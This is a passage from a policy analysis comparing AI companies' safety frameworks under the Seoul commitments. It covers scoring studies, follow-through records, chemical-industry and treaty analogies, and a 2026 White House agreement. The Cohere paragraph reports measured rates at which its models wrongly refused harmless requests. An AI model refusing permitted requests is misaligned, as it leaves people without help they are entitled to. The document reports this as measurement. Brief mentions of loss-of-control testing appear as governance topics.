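Even that version limited its three-monthly tests for loss of control to "frontier AI", meaning systems with the highest capabilities that exist now or will within a few years. A lower tier, "hyper-scale AI", had no testing schedule. Naver's models trailed the frontier, so it was unclear whether they would ever qualify for the tests. The Seoul definition has the same weakness.

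The current version, which Naver published in July 2026, no longer mentions loss of control, biochemical weapons, tests every three months or a rule against deployment. It aims to protect users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem" from physical harm, economic loss and unjust discrimination. Its strictest requirements apply to services that could have a serious impact in areas Korean law classes as high-impact. Naver must assess these services before launch and keep evaluating them afterwards. It also checks whether services meet its safety standards, but the framework doesn't specify what happens to one that fails. The board of directors makes the final decisions, and a new AI Safety Center supports and oversees the teams that run the services.

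Naver gives sensible reasons for the change. Its services now combine its own models with models from other companies, and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. But the new framework also applies to teams that develop models, and it sets no capability level at which they must test a model more thoroughly.

### Duties that apply now and duties that wait

| Company | Applies now | Waits for a more capable model |
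|---|---|---|
| G42 | Capability tests, with an internal report at least every six months; yearly outside audits; anonymous reporting of violations; yearly public reports | Higher levels of security and misuse protection; a halt if safeguards aren't ready |
| Magic | Tests every quarter; reports on how it is carrying out the policy | Detailed tests for dangerous abilities; strong safeguards; a halt to development if they fall short |
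| Cohere | Safety evaluation before launch; no significant regressions; break-in tests before major releases | Nothing |
| Naver (2026 version) | Safety measures matched to each service's reach and impact; assessment before launch for the riskiest | Nothing |

*Compiled from the companies' own documents and from the excerpts and descriptions in METR's and SaferAI's comparisons.*

G42 and Magic both promised work that starts immediately, and G42 promised a fair amount of it. The commitments in the last column require nothing of either company at least until its models improve, so critics who call trailing developers' thresholds idle are right about those.

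Cohere's duties, by contrast, all apply today, so none of them prepares it for a model that could help with a catastrophe. Its customers would probably insist on many of them anyway. Cohere writes that businesses "expect and require" high standards of safety and security, and it follows SOC 2, a common auditing standard for companies that handle other firms' data. The framework makes these practices easier for outsiders to examine, but the Seoul commitments may not have added much to them.

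When Cohere can see how people use its models, it looks for abuse and cuts off offending accounts. But many customers run the models on their own computers, where Cohere has no access, and it leaves the monitoring to them.

### Nine common elements

In December 2025, METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine common elements. All four of these companies' frameworks include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, but they differ on the other six elements.

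| Element | G42 | Magic | Naver (2024 version) | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | Yes | No | No | No |
| When and how often to test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
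| **Total out of nine** | **9** | **7** | **5** | **4** |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also have all nine. xAI, a fast follower, has six, one fewer than Magic.

Of the elements missing from Magic's policy, the one on testing probably matters most. A model can do badly on a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or no tools, and a determined attacker would try harder. Magic's heavier duties depend on a benchmark score, so a half-hearted test could postpone them. The other missing element is a set of conditions for halting deployment. The policy has conditions only for halting development, so it is unclear whether Magic could still release a model it had already finished.

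Naver's total is out of date. Using the 2026 version of its framework would remove the conditions for halting deployment and perhaps the testing schedule from the count, leaving three or four elements.

A checklist like this is easy to verify but crude. It gives Cohere and Anthropic the same credit for accountability, although Cohere delegates the final decision to one executive and Anthropic describes several layers of review.

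### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI's study measures how detailed each element of a framework is and how firmly the company commits to it. Stelling and colleagues gave each framework a mark from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, where 0% means the company doesn't mention the subject. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher marked the governance criteria and another marked the rest, then two more checked all the marks for consistency. The criteria fall into four areas that count equally towards the total, and have different weights within each area.

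For example, one criterion is how often a company tests its models. Anthropic scored 100% because it sets a schedule based on both time and computing power. Naver scored 90% for the 2024 version of its framework, and Cohere scored 0%.

| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Setting limits | Safeguards and monitoring | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
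| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver (2024 version) | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Trailing developers tend to write weaker frameworks. The seven trailing developers average 15%, and the five leaders and fast followers average 25%. G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere average about 13%, compared with 22% for the other eight companies, but those eight include Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, so this comparison mixes company size with distance from the frontier. There are plenty of exceptions. xAI has the lowest safeguards score of all twelve, below Cohere, Magic and Naver, and Naver scores higher than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on governance.

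Naver also gets about a third of its ten points under SaferAI's weights from just two provisions, the testing schedule and a board committee that oversees risk. The 2026 version keeps the committee but drops the schedule, which would lower the score. Naver might regain a little for its new AI Safety Center, since the study gives credit for a central risk team.

The scores are based on what companies write rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little will score worse than one that writes a good document and ignores it. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process would work. A company can get credit for setting a threshold that is too high to be useful.

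### G42's third place

G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Google DeepMind. This is the clearest evidence that a company behind the frontier can write a relatively strong framework. However, Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution. An organisation that grades a framework it helped to write will tend to find what it was looking for, even if it grades honestly. METR's result isn't fully independent either, since G42 also developed the framework with METR.

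G42's rank also depends heavily on its governance score. Averaged over only the other three areas, G42 scores about 20% and would rank fifth, behind Google DeepMind and Meta at about 23% but still ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and xAI.

Google DeepMind's low score is partly due to tentative wording, which SaferAI's study marks down. For example, the company says it "may" update its safety arguments if it considers this necessary. Assessments that also count research and published test results rank it higher. AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's ratings site, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. G42's result is therefore good evidence about its document but weak evidence that it manages risk better than Google DeepMind.

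Even with these discounts, G42 shows that a trailing developer can produce a substantial framework. Its promises of yearly audits and a risk board are public, whoever helped to draft them. G42 had two expert organisations to work with, and the more useful lesson may be that other trailing developers could write better frameworks with similar help.

### Provisions the leaders could copy

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the group of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The appendix to the study shows which ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia account for ten of the 16 without any help from the other four companies. G42, Cohere and Magic lead or share the lead on the remaining six:

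- **A management risk committee.** G42 scored 90% for its governance board. Meta came next with 25%, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got 0%.
- **Outside audits.** G42 scored 90% for promising yearly audits of whether it follows the framework. Anthropic scored 75% because its reviews cover procedure and not whether the safeguards work.
- **Security goals for each threshold.** G42 scored 90% for describing which attackers each level of security should keep out.
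- **Ranking risks by likelihood and severity.** Cohere scored 75%, and Anthropic and Meta 25%.
- **Outside review of test methods.** G42 and Magic shared the lead, with only 25%.
- **Looking for unknown risks.** G42 shared the lead with Amazon and Nvidia, with only 10%.

Naver isn't on this list, but its 90% for board oversight equals OpenAI's.

These results partly support the claim that leaders can learn from trailing developers. The useful examples are mostly about organisation. Half of the 16 criteria concern governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and airlines. G42 also leads or shares the lead on five of the six, so the conflict of interest affects most of the list. Without G42, the remaining examples are Cohere's method of ranking risks and Magic's modest promise to consult outsiders.

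Stelling and colleagues also suggest that ambitious promises may be easier to make for companies with weaker models. That may be true of G42's security goals, because keeping state-sponsored hackers away from a model is very expensive, and G42 may not have to attempt it for years. It is less true of the risk committee, which G42 could set up straight away.

### Theatre or brevity?

Low scores could mean that a company wrote just enough to satisfy the pledge, or that it wrote a short policy because its models pose little risk at present. The study can't show which, partly because its standard is deliberately demanding, and even Anthropic got only about a third of the marks.

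Some of the missing provisions are easy to excuse. For example, companies score points in the study for plans to prove that a model won't escape human control. Magic scored 5% on this, Cohere and Naver scored 0%, and Anthropic scored only 14%. Nobody has a good method for proving it yet, and a start-up with a middling coding model has better uses for its time than working on one.

Other omissions are harder to defend because the missing provisions would cost little at any level of risk. Magic, Naver and Cohere all scored 0% on letting employees report violations safely, while G42 scored 90%. However, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon also scored 0%, so this failing isn't limited to companies behind the frontier.

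A better test of whether a framework is proportionate or empty is whether it commits the company to do more as its models improve. Magic's policy is short, but it does this, and G42's framework does so in more detail. Magic's policy is reasonable for a company with weak models, provided that Magic runs its tests properly and acts on the results.

Cohere's 19-page framework covers ordinary security thoroughly but doesn't set the thresholds for severe risks that the Seoul commitments ask of signatories. Cohere openly argues against capability thresholds and explains what it does instead. Most published tallies count it as having complied, even though it has refused to do part of what it signed up to.

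Naver is the more worrying case because it promised to watch for severe risks, then replaced its framework with one that omits that promise. By the standard that excludes IBM's and Samsung's documents, Naver's current framework probably doesn't count either, which would raise the number of signatories without a proper framework from eight to nine. Excluding Cohere's as well would make it ten, half of the twenty companies that signed.

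## Whether signing changes conduct and spreads good practice

G42, Naver, Cohere and Magic have published safety frameworks, but little since then that would let an outsider check whether they follow them. G42 has issued a progress report, Cohere has published results from some ordinary safety tests, and Naver has rewritten its framework. Magic appears to have published nothing since its framework. None of the four seems to have released results from a test of whether its models could help cause a catastrophe.

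This doesn't prove that the companies ignored their promises, since they may have kept some work private. Even a fuller record wouldn't prove that signing changed what companies did, because some would have done the same work anyway. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises findings from the *International AI Safety Report*, says that implementation of companies' frameworks "can be mixed" and is hard for outsiders to verify.

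### What the four companies did next

The clearest effect of signing is that companies wrote safety frameworks. Naver published its first framework four weeks after the Seoul summit. G42 says its teams began working intensively on theirs after the summit.

G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* committed the company to yearly transparency reports, one of its more visible promises, and the first came out eight months later. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a review process in which a committee must approve sensitive and frontier systems before launch, business units have trained contact people, and employees can raise concerns anonymously through a hotline run by an outside firm. By then, 92% of full-time staff had completed basic training.

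Much of the rest was still to come. G42 described the executive council at the top of this structure as "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the council had not yet done much. The company gave no test results for the biological and cyber thresholds in its framework, and wrote that it "will conduct" annual outside audits, the first of which wasn't due until February 2026. But G42's schedule put red-teaming and monitoring between the sixth and twelfth months, so that work should have been under way. Aletihad, an Emirati newspaper, had reported that the transparency report would share "key safety insights", but those in the first one are mostly about governance.

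G42 also launched an "X-Risks Leaderboard" to put the framework into practice, a platform for measuring models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Its scores could supply much of what the transparency report lacks, but they don't seem to be public.

Naver's record is harder to judge because the quarterly tests promised in its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) may never have applied to its models. In December 2025, Naver's new reasoning model scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. The best models from Google and OpenAI scored 73, according to Finejin's *Naver's new AI model ranks second among Korean models in global benchmark*.

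Naver's *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) compares one of the company's models with rivals on Korean school exams, medical licensing questions and translation. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), which covers the model that scored 44, adds tests with images and on tasks such as handling customer service requests. Neither report appears to include a test for loss of control or help with biochemical weapons, the dangers that Naver had highlighted in 2024. On safety, both refer to Naver's 2021 AI ethics guidelines.

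The missing tests probably did little harm, since far more capable models were already available for download. But Naver released the second model's weights, which it can't undo, so running a few cheap benchmarks of the kind METR suggests would have been a sensible precaution.

Naver has taken some practical steps since. Its AI Safety Center opened in March 2026, and *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reported that the company had applied its new review process to AI Tab, a service unveiled that June, from design to launch. Naver also promises to publish regular reports on its safety work. It cites South Korea's AI Basic Act as one reason for the new approach. Some of its safety work predates the pledge. In April 2024, a month before the summit, it held a public contest in which participants tried to get language models to give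 biased, illegal or otherwise harmful answers.

Cohere has published more test results than the other three, though they concern everyday harms. *Command A* (2025), its report on the model of that name, compares the model's safety with competitors' and measures how often it refuses harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of questions most of which sound dangerous but aren't, Command A wrongly refused 1.1%, compared with 4.8% for an earlier Cohere model. On Cohere's own test set, Command A wrongly refused 7.1%, up from 5.3% for the earlier model. Wrongful refusals mainly make a model less useful, but outsiders need this kind of comparison between successive models to check Cohere's promise of "no significant regressions".

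Cohere's *Command A+* (2026) describes a newer model, released in May 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence lets anyone modify and sell copies, and Cohere can't watch for abuse of copies that other people run. Cohere labelled its framework version 1.0 and promised updates, but it is unclear whether the company has issued any.

Magic appears to have published no test results, policy update or model card under its policy, although it promised to test its models every quarter. It may have run the tests privately or had no new model to test.

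### Publishing and catching up

If the readiness argument is right, a trailing developer that signs will have its framework in place by the time it approaches the frontier. So far, there has been little overlap between the companies that published frameworks and those that caught up.

| Trailing signatories of 2024 | Published a severe-risk framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Came within months of the frontier | Amazon | MiniMax, Zhipu |
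| Stayed further back or dropped out | Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

*MiniMax is placed by its position in late 2025.*

Seven of the fourteen companies published a framework and three caught up, but only Amazon did both. This doesn't show that publishing a framework makes a company less likely to catch up, because if the two were unrelated, chance would produce an overlap of one company or none half the time. Still, most of the frameworks came from companies that had less need of them, while Zhipu released its most dangerous model without one.

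Amazon is also the best example of a trailing developer acting on its framework. In 2025 its researchers published *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a study of what was then the company's most capable model. They tested whether it could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research, using benchmarks, expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helped people. They concluded it was safe to release under the commitments Amazon had made at the Paris summit.

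Advocates of wide membership hope for this, and the explicit link to the commitments suggests that signing helped. But Amazon isn't a typical trailing developer. It can easily afford such a study, and it had been selling Anthropic's models to customers who would probably ask how Amazon's own models compared on safety.

### The White House commitments

The most systematic comparison of AI companies' promises with their conduct covers an earlier pledge, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. These covered areas such as red-teaming, security for model weights and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

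Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed it had met it by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

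The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven scored zero for securing their model weights. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023, most of them less advanced, averaged 45%.

Ten of these companies also signed the Seoul commitments, so their scores can be grouped by distance from the frontier.

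| Seoul signatories in the White House study | Average score |
|---|---|
| At the frontier: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 80% |
| Fast follower: Meta | 67% |
| Large trailing developers: Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia | 61% |
| Trailing start-ups: Cohere, Inflection AI | 40% |

*Averages calculated from the scores in Wang and colleagues; the grouping by distance is approximate.*

A company's size seems to matter as well as its distance from the frontier. Microsoft scored 73%, close to Google's 77%, even though its own models were well behind. The start-ups scored lowest overall, but one of them, Inflection AI, was the only company besides Google to get the point for giving its trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

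### Why the first signatories scored higher

Extra time is a weak explanation for the gap between the first and second groups, because they signed only about two months apart and both had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better fit the first group's existing business practices. Some of the later signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly sell other kinds of software, so promises about protecting model weights were less relevant to their business.

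The scoring method may also have widened the gap. It rewards disclosure, which probably favours companies with large policy and communications teams. Credit for one indicator, sharing information about risks, went largely to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of six leading companies. Those companies also had the six highest overall scores. An equally careful company outside the association could still find that credit hard to get.

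Inflection AI helps test these explanations because it signed with the first group but scored only 37%, about the same as the weakest members of the second. Without it, the first group would average 74%. Signing early evidently didn't raise the score of a company with limited resources and, by the time of the scoring, smaller ambitions.

A bigger limitation is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. Cohere scored 43% after signing, and the pledge might have done a lot of good if its earlier score was 20%, or nothing if it was already 43%. The study shows that the same pledge didn't bring weaker companies up to the leaders' level, but not whether they improved. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they have done, partly to make this easier to judge.

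The White House made one change, to the models covered, when the second group joined. The July text covered models more powerful than any then released, which would have excluded most of the newcomers' products. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own current best, so trailing developers had duties for their next model, however far behind it was. The Seoul commitments, written eight months later, went back to a comparison with the most advanced models in the industry.

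### Grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is more recent and covers some companies that never signed at Seoul. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest, between 2.0 and 2.7 on a scale where 4.3 is an A+, and the other six scored much lower.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade | Score |
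|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Mistral came last, below both of the companies that hadn't signed, and failed five of the six areas graded. The institute criticised Mistral's leaders for consistently downplaying the risks of frontier AI. An original Seoul signatory can therefore go two years without publishing the framework it promised and score worse on this measure of safety than a company that made no commitments there.

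Z.ai and Alibaba are a closer comparison, since they work under the same Chinese rules and both released strong open-weight models. Their scores differ by a hundredth of a point, even though signatories have a small advantage because signing at Seoul is one of the index's 37 indicators. The institute thought both companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

Z.ai answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and reviewers found it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Signing may have encouraged this, or the company may have signed because it was already more willing to deal with foreign organisations.

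Publishing a framework didn't guarantee a good grade either. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after publishing a more detailed framework, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh despite having one. The institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

Six companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, the reviewers could weight the evidence as they saw fit, and the index leaves out G42, Naver, Cohere and Magic. Still, if signing by itself made a large difference to conduct, one would expect some trace of it in the index.

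### Borrowing in China

Even if signing did little to change the companies' own conduct, it might have helped spread good practice to others. The best-known possible example is the Chinese pledge of December 2024. Seventeen companies signed it under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-guided body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their systems can do, and support research on frontier risks.

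METR recommends Singer's article, discussed earlier, for its account of how this pledge mirrors the Seoul commitments. The Chinese version mainly omits the most demanding part of those commitments, the duty to set thresholds and hold back a model that crosses them. Its drafters seem to have borrowed the parts about organisation and testing.

A trailing developer's signature probably did not make this possible. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to have signed at Seoul by then, and anyone could read the text without its help. Most of the companies in the domestic pledge, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had never signed the international one. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list two months after the domestic pledge, so the domestic pledge may have influenced their decision to join.

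Zhipu's presence may have made the Seoul text easier to copy by making it look less like a Western project, which would support wide membership. But nobody seems to have produced evidence from the drafters that it mattered.

A second case is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Its "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings resemble the thresholds leading developers use, and it covers similar dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The laboratory has also tested a range of models for these dangers and published the results, which is more than most trailing signatories have done.

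Neither organisation had signed the Seoul commitments. They were able to work from the leaders' published frameworks and general risk management standards. Zhipu, which had signed, still had no framework almost a year later, even though a Chinese template was now available. In China, then, the ideas spread mainly through research institutes and a government-guided alliance, and Zhipu's signature had little publicly visible effect.

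### Borrowing in South Korea

South Korea supports the advocates' case better, because Naver clearly learned from a leading developer. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and aimed to evaluate its models after every three months of further training progress and whenever effective compute grew sixfold. A month later, Naver adopted the same two intervals for its frontier systems and suggested using compute as an indicator of performance.

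Signing probably gave Naver a reason to write a framework, and Google DeepMind's example supplied part of the content. This is a benefit of including Naver, but it only shows good practice spreading from a leader to a trailing developer. The argument for norm diffusion also depends on good practice spreading from there to other companies. The benefit didn't last either, since Naver dropped the testing schedule in 2026.

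The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* described Naver's framework as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. Four months later, Kakao, Naver's main domestic rival, announced an AI Safety Initiative with its own process for finding and managing risks, although it hadn't signed the Seoul commitments. The timing suggests that Naver's example may have influenced Kakao. But Kakao was also responding to a national debate about AI risks, and South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act that December.

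Samsung, the other Korean signatory, produced a framework that covers only AI running on its devices. If one company's signature reliably encouraged others in its country to adopt similar standards, Samsung should have been among the easiest to influence, since it had made the same promise as Naver.

Korean law now seems to have more influence than either company's example. Naver's current framework borrows from the law, and other Korean firms have to comply with the same law whether or not Naver's example influences them.

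### Evidence from the chemical industry

Companies in older industries have signed voluntary codes for decades, and researchers have much better data on how those companies behaved afterward. The closest parallel to the Seoul commitments is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation.

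Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. But during the 1990s, members reported on their own progress, and the association didn't require outside audits or expel companies for falling short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. The data covered more than 3,000 plants, some owned by members of the programme and others by non-members. Because large plants release more than small ones, King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with what would be normal for its size and type of production. They also gave more weight to more toxic chemicals.

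Members were dirtier than comparable non-members on average, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. King and Lenox took this as a sign that companies could use membership to protect their reputations while leaving the effort to others. A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used different statistical methods and data up to 2001. It found that plants owned by participating companies raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by other companies.

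These results are evidence against the idea that signing is harmless at worst. A signature that reduces outside pressure on a company can leave the public worse off, as critics of compliance theatre fear.

### ISO 14001

A different programme, ISO 14001, did better. It is an international standard, first published in 1996, for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. It requires a plant to identify its environmental effects, set goals, assign responsibilities and correct its mistakes, but it doesn't set limits on pollution. To earn a certificate, the plant must satisfy an outside auditor, who returns regularly and can recommend withdrawing the certificate.

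Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash published two studies of American facilities in 2005. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* covered about 3,700 facilities and found that certification improved compliance with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords* covered more than 3,000 facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others.

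Cleaner plants may have been more likely to seek a certificate in the first place. To account for this, Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance, and modelled the decision to join separately from its effects. These methods reduce the problem but can't entirely remove it, because managers who care about pollution may differ in ways that don't appear in the records.

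| Programme | Who checks | What a company can lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The companies themselves | Very little | Members improved more slowly than non-members |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Its certificate | Better compliance and larger cuts in emissions |
| Seoul commitments | Watchdogs and researchers, mostly from public documents | Its reputation | Not measured |

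The most likely reason for the difference is outside checking backed by a sanction. The sanction doesn't have to be severe. Potoski and Prakash called ISO 14001's enforcement a "weak sword" because auditors' findings stay private and the worst penalty is losing the certificate. But a company whose customers want to see the certificate still has a reason to meet the standard.

On this evidence, the Seoul commitments look more like Responsible Care in the 1990s. Critics can publish bad grades, but nobody officially decides whether a company has complied, and Mistral and Zhipu were still signatories 16 months after missing the deadline. Most of the companies' own frameworks include little checking either. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve zero for involving internal auditors.

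### How far the comparison holds

The comparison is limited because the two environmental programmes differed in more than their auditing, and plants were not randomly assigned to them. Plants volunteered for ISO 14001 individually, whereas Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association that companies had other reasons to join. The Seoul signatories also volunteered, which makes them slightly more like the ISO 14001 plants, though a government invitation to a summit adds some pressure.

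A more serious difference is in measurement. King and Lenox could count pounds of toxic chemicals because the law required plants to report them. There is no equivalent record of dangerous AI capabilities. An auditor who visited Naver in 2025 could have checked whether it ran its tests on schedule, but not whether it would hold back a valuable model.

ISO 14001 also worked alongside the law. American plants already faced inspectors and fines, so certification helped them meet existing legal duties. Most small trailing developers have no legal duties on severe risks, so an auditor can check only the company's own promises, which could be very modest.

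Commercial incentives also differ. Large manufacturers such as Ford and General Motors required their suppliers to get ISO 14001 certificates, which made losing one expensive. Business customers already ask AI companies for proof of data security, as Cohere's framework shows. They have less reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the harm would mostly fall on other people. Governments that buy AI systems might ask, and would be the obvious customers to start with.

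G42 plans to align its practices with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems that works much like ISO 14001. If it sought certification, an outside auditor would check that its committees meet, that staff assess risks and that someone follows up on problems. This would make it harder for G42 to ignore its own framework. It wouldn't establish that G42 had set its biological threshold in the right place. Auditors would need expertise in testing models to judge that, and few organisations have it.

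## Whether wide membership weakens what the leaders promise

Even with good auditors, wide membership would be a mistake if getting Samsung and Cohere to sign meant accepting a weaker promise from OpenAI. The leaders' models are the most dangerous, so a small loss of safety among the leaders could outweigh a considerable improvement among developers further behind. Critics who say wide membership dilutes commitments have offered little evidence that this happened at Seoul, but political scientists have debated for thirty years whether treaties get weaker as they gain members.

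### Breadth and depth in treaties

States keep most of their treaty promises, usually without any threat of punishment, but this may only be because the treaties ask for little more than the states had already planned to do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), responding to scholars who had concluded in the early 1990s that treaties need little enforcement. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argued that deep treaties do need enforcement because they give members more reason to cheat.

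*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) argues that the states that want the most cooperation should agree on strict terms among themselves, then admit others as they become willing to accept those terms. If everyone joins at the start, reluctant states help write the rules.

Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) with a formal model showing that the trade-off between wide membership and strong commitments comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant state can join on modest terms and nobody else has to promise less. Some treaties work this way, including the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It let developing countries that used little of these chemicals delay their cuts by ten years, while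 rich countries kept to the original schedule.

### Three firms and one standard

Suppose three AI firms are discussing how many weeks of outside testing to do before each major release. Firm A leads, B is close behind and C is far behind. With no pledge, A would do six weeks of testing, B three and C none. The most they would agree to is twelve weeks for A, eight for B and two for C.

If a pledge sets one standard and every member has to accept it, the standard can't be higher than the lowest of these limits.

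| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total | Added by the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| A and B only, common standard of 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 7 |
| All three, common standard of 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| All three, separate standards | 12 | 8 | 2 | 22 | 13 |

*Weeks of testing before each major release. Firms may do more than they promise.*

Admitting C to the common standard adds two weeks of testing from C but loses seven from A and B. Everyone then complies, but A and B are only doing what they would have done anyway, which is the situation Downs and his colleagues warned about. With separate standards, C can join without any loss of testing.

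The last row is optimistic, though, because if each firm writes its own standard, A could commit only to the six weeks it had already planned. Separate standards keep C from weakening A's promise, but someone still has to press A to promise more. The example also assumes that the most A will promise doesn't depend on what C does, which may be false if C is a serious competitor.

### Separate standards at Seoul

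The Seoul commitments are much closer to the last row than to the third, because each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Naver's signature can't lower Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons. Wide membership could have weakened only the shared wording, such as the promise to halt "in the extreme".

The commitments were still fairly shallow for the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the summit, so all three had already met their main new obligation. Naver and G42 had to write a framework from scratch, so by the measure Downs and his colleagues use, the pledge was deeper for trailing developers than for leaders. The compliance record fits this, since all three leaders have a framework, while half of the trailing developers never published one.

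The text may be this shallow because the hosts modelled it on what the leaders were already doing, rather than because trailing developers weakened it. In that case, a pledge with three signatories would have been just as undemanding. Drafts could show whether anyone softened a clause to keep a particular company involved, but none seem to be public.

The main alternative would have been to start with a small, strict group, as Downs and his colleagues advise. This works best when outsiders badly want to join. Staying out of a trade agreement means losing access to markets, but a company loses very little by staying out of a safety pledge, so Samsung might have taken a long time to apply.

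### The White House Joint Commitment

The American government has since tried something close to the narrow list critics want. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Of these companies, only Nvidia was a developer behind the frontier when the Seoul list was drawn up, and it was presumably included because it makes the chips the others need.

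Each company promised four "layers" of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team with the power to check these controls and make sure that someone fixes any problems;
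- an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

Trump's AI agreement is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It has no capability thresholds, and no company promised to hold back a model. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

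The original text had no deadlines either, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team |
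| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
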